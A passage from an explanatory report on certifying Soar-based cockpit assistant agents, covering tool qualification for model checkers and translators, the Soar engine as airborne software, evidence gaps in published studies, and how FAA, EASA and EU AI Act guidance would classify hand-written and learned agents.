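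Uppaal or nuXmv would fall into the same class as the translator. Between 2014 and 2016, Rockwell Collins and the University of Iowa carried out a simulated qualification of another model checker, Kind 2. NASA published the work, and an applicant could use it as a template. Kind 2 can write its proof in a form that a much smaller program can check, and the applicant may then need to qualify only the smaller program.

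A second simulated qualification, also published by NASA, covered the code analyser CodeHawk and Java PathFinder, the tool that Dennis, Fisher and colleagues extended to run agent programs directly. Bush, Oglesby and Bhatt, who reported on the qualification, also investigated how to reduce the risks of using one formal tool's output as another's input. Those risks arise when a translator is followed by a checker, because the result is only as reliable as the less reliable of the two tools.

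One safeguard is to translate the Soar agent through two separate toolchains and compare the resulting models. The Uppaal and nuXmv models differ on an engine failure at exactly 140 knots, which would have led an engineer to check the Soar manual. The comparison can't reveal omissions that both translators share, such as substates.

#### The Soar engine

The Soar engine runs on board the aircraft, so the applicant has to treat it as airborne software at the same software level as the agent, not as a tool under DO-330. The evidence includes requirements, design documents, traceability and tests. Researchers wrote Soar for other purposes, so the applicant would have to produce most of this evidence afterwards.

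Soar also contains far more code than the take-off agent uses. The applicant would have to remove the code for chunking, reinforcement learning and the long-term memories, or show that it can't run by accident. Soar allocates memory as it runs, and its matching time depends on what working memory contains, so memory use and matching time both need a proven upper limit. The 2018 agent runs on JSoar, which adds a Java virtual machine to the software.

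A small agent with fixed rules would take less work to certify if the Soar engine were not installed on the aircraft. A program could instead convert the 15 rules into plain code, with a fixed order of priority in place of Soar's preference test. At level C, this converter would need TQL-3 unless the developers reviewed and tested the generated code as if a person had written it. The conversion would be much harder for an agent that uses substates or learns.

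### The published studies against these demands

The co-pilot researchers were testing methods, not applying for a certificate, so gaps in the certification evidence are to be expected. The ratings below are judgements based on their published work.

| Demand | Take-off agent, 2018 | Air-taxi agent, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | **Partly met.** They come from an airline handbook, but no published property forbids a late "abandon" | **Partly met.** Contracts cover the agent and the pilot, but no severity or assurance level stands behind them |
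| Traceability | **Partly met.** Each rule becomes one automaton, but no published chain links a hazard to a rule | **Partly met.** The team compared contracts with program properties by hand and found a missing check |
| Translation | **Partly met.** A guarantee covers single rules, but not ties or substates | **Partly met.** The team found and corrected two errors, but published no proof for the nuXmv translator |
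| Environment assumptions | **Partly met.** The designers stated a simple speed model, but did not justify it from flight data | **Partly met.** A template describes the aircraft, and the pilot always answers. A 2025 study then examined a silent pilot |
| Target code | **Not addressed.** The agent ran with a flight simulator, not on a flight computer | **Not addressed.** The same is true, and the Java program that compares sensors was outside the proofs |
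| Tool qualification | **Not addressed.** The designers describe no qualification of the translator or Uppaal | **Not addressed.** The researchers describe none for the translator, AGREE or nuXmv |

Translation is the hardest of the partly met demands to complete. *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents* states that "fundamental differences" between cognitive and formal representations remained to be addressed. The 2021 proof for timed automata partly addresses these differences for the rules, but not for the engine.

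The target-code gap looks easier to close. *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering* (Tahat, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) describes a process at Collins Aerospace that turns English requirements into contracts and then into verified application code. A language model writes the contracts and repairs the code, and formal tools accept or reject the results. The example is an infant-incubator controller with more than 40 contracts. It can be deployed on several platforms, including seL4, a small operating-system kernel with its own formal proofs. The take-off agent is about as simple as that controller, so a similar process could work if the developers replaced Soar with plain code.

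### Whether the new rules for AI reach a hand-written agent

Aviation authorities are preparing additional guidance for AI. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first issued in July 2024, defines AI to include any machine that makes recommendations for objectives set by people, which covers the take-off agent. But the roadmap addresses a narrower problem. Designers of ordinary software can derive each detailed requirement from the one above it, whereas the thousands of weights in a neural network come from data and can't be traced back through requirements in this way.

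A hand-written Soar rule preserves traceability from requirements to code. The FAA's policy is to use existing aviation requirements and methods except where they prove inadequate, so an agent with fixed rules would be assessed under DO-178C.

The roadmap's guidance on describing AI applies to the agent however it gets its rules. The FAA wants developers to avoid describing AI as if it were human, and states that "AI cannot be a copilot" or take part in crew resource management. It says such language blurs who is responsible and leads pilots to expect a machine to fail as a person would. The functions remain possible. For example, the air-taxi team could keep the rule that the agent waits for an acknowledgement, but would have to present it as an equipment requirement for which the designer is responsible.

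The FAA also wants companies to gain experience on functions whose failure has minor effects. The "abandon" call would be a poor first project by that standard, and a reminder that the crew has not yet entered V1 would be better.

#### Where Europe draws the line

In Europe the answer is less clear, because the EU's AI Act defines an AI system by its ability to *infer* how to produce outputs. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". But they count expert systems and inference engines as AI, and mention matching and chaining among the operations such systems use. A Soar agent fits both descriptions, because people wrote all of its rules and an engine matches and chains them.

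EASA's latest concept paper makes a similar distinction, according to the essay *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026). A traditional program has hand-written, fully traceable rules, while a knowledge-based system has a reasoning engine that derives its own conclusions. By that test, the 2018 agent is closer to a traditional program, because an engineer can trace each callout to one or two rules. An agent that predicts results in substates is closer to a knowledge-based system. The Commission's guidelines are not binding and call for case-by-case assessment, so an applicant should settle the agent's classification with EASA early.

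In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07. Unmanned Airspace reported that they cover supervised and unsupervised machine learning, with knowledge-based systems and reinforcement learning to follow. The first proposal therefore covers neither a hand-written Soar agent nor the reinforcement learning in the air-taxi agent. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March, that EASA had not yet responded to them, and that a second proposal would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

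In June, EASA (2026) published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, which extends the technical guidance to symbolic AI, reinforcement learning and advanced automation. It was open for comment until 12 August. It is the first EASA guidance on AI that is clearly relevant to Soar, but it is still a proposal.

The two published agents would fall into different EASA levels of AI. The take-off agent would be level 1 because it supports a decision that the pilot makes. The sensor agent would be level 2 because it acts by itself, under human oversight, when it changes sensors after five seconds of silence. At level 2, EASA accepts the language of human-AI teaming, which the FAA avoids.

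#### Agents that learn before they fly

The FAA uses the term *learned AI* for a system that learns during development and then stays fixed. A Soar agent that learned its warning preferences in a simulator would fit this definition. It would be easier to certify than a neural network because it has only a few learned numbers, each attached to a named choice. An engineer can say what each number does but cannot derive its value from a requirement.

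EASA addresses this problem with *learning assurance*, which *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) describes as the equivalent of development assurance for traditional software. It includes precisely defining the conditions in which the system may operate. For the air-taxi agent, the developers would also have to show that the scripted pilot represented real pilots. The contradictory preferences in the 2025 paper would be hard to defend.

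SAE's G-34 committee and EUROCAE's WG-114 are jointly working on a standard for AI. The FAA's roadmap lists it as a standard for learned AI and gives no completion date, so it is of little use for a hand-written agent. In 2024, the FAA expected that internationally agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible between 2027 and 2029.

There is also no approved cockpit system to use as a precedent. In *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026) describe AI for the cockpit and the air traffic control room as being in research and development.

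#### Agents that learn in service

The FAA treats *learning AI*, which keeps changing in operation, as a separate and lower priority. Nobody can approve each new version, so the applicant would have to assure the learning process itself. In its roadmap, the FAA expects this to remain a research subject for more than three years and suggests that it may need new regulations, such as requirements for active monitoring or repeated certification.

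The safeguard of learning on the ground and checking before use, described earlier, fits the FAA's category of learned AI. Each update counts as a new version and needs its own evidence. An agent that learned after every flight would therefore need new approvals faster than anyone could complete the work.

Proving the properties for every value the agent could learn might avoid this problem. The crew already changes V1 before each take-off, but the developers don't recertify the software each time because they have shown that it works across the permitted range. The same argument could apply to a learned number with fixed limits, although the roadmap doesn't discuss this case and the applicant would still have to show that crews can predict the agent's behaviour.

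The monitor corresponds to what the FAA calls runtime assurance, which it lists as a research topic. The FAA asks why a backup that can guarantee safe behaviour shouldn't be the main system. The take-off agent's monitor cannot replace the agent because it guarantees only that nobody hears "abandon" too late, and a system that never spoke would also meet that guarantee.

Chunking has no comparable workaround. DO-178C requires developers to identify exactly which software they tested and to control every change to it. If the agent learns even one new rule during a flight, the aircraft lands with unapproved software.
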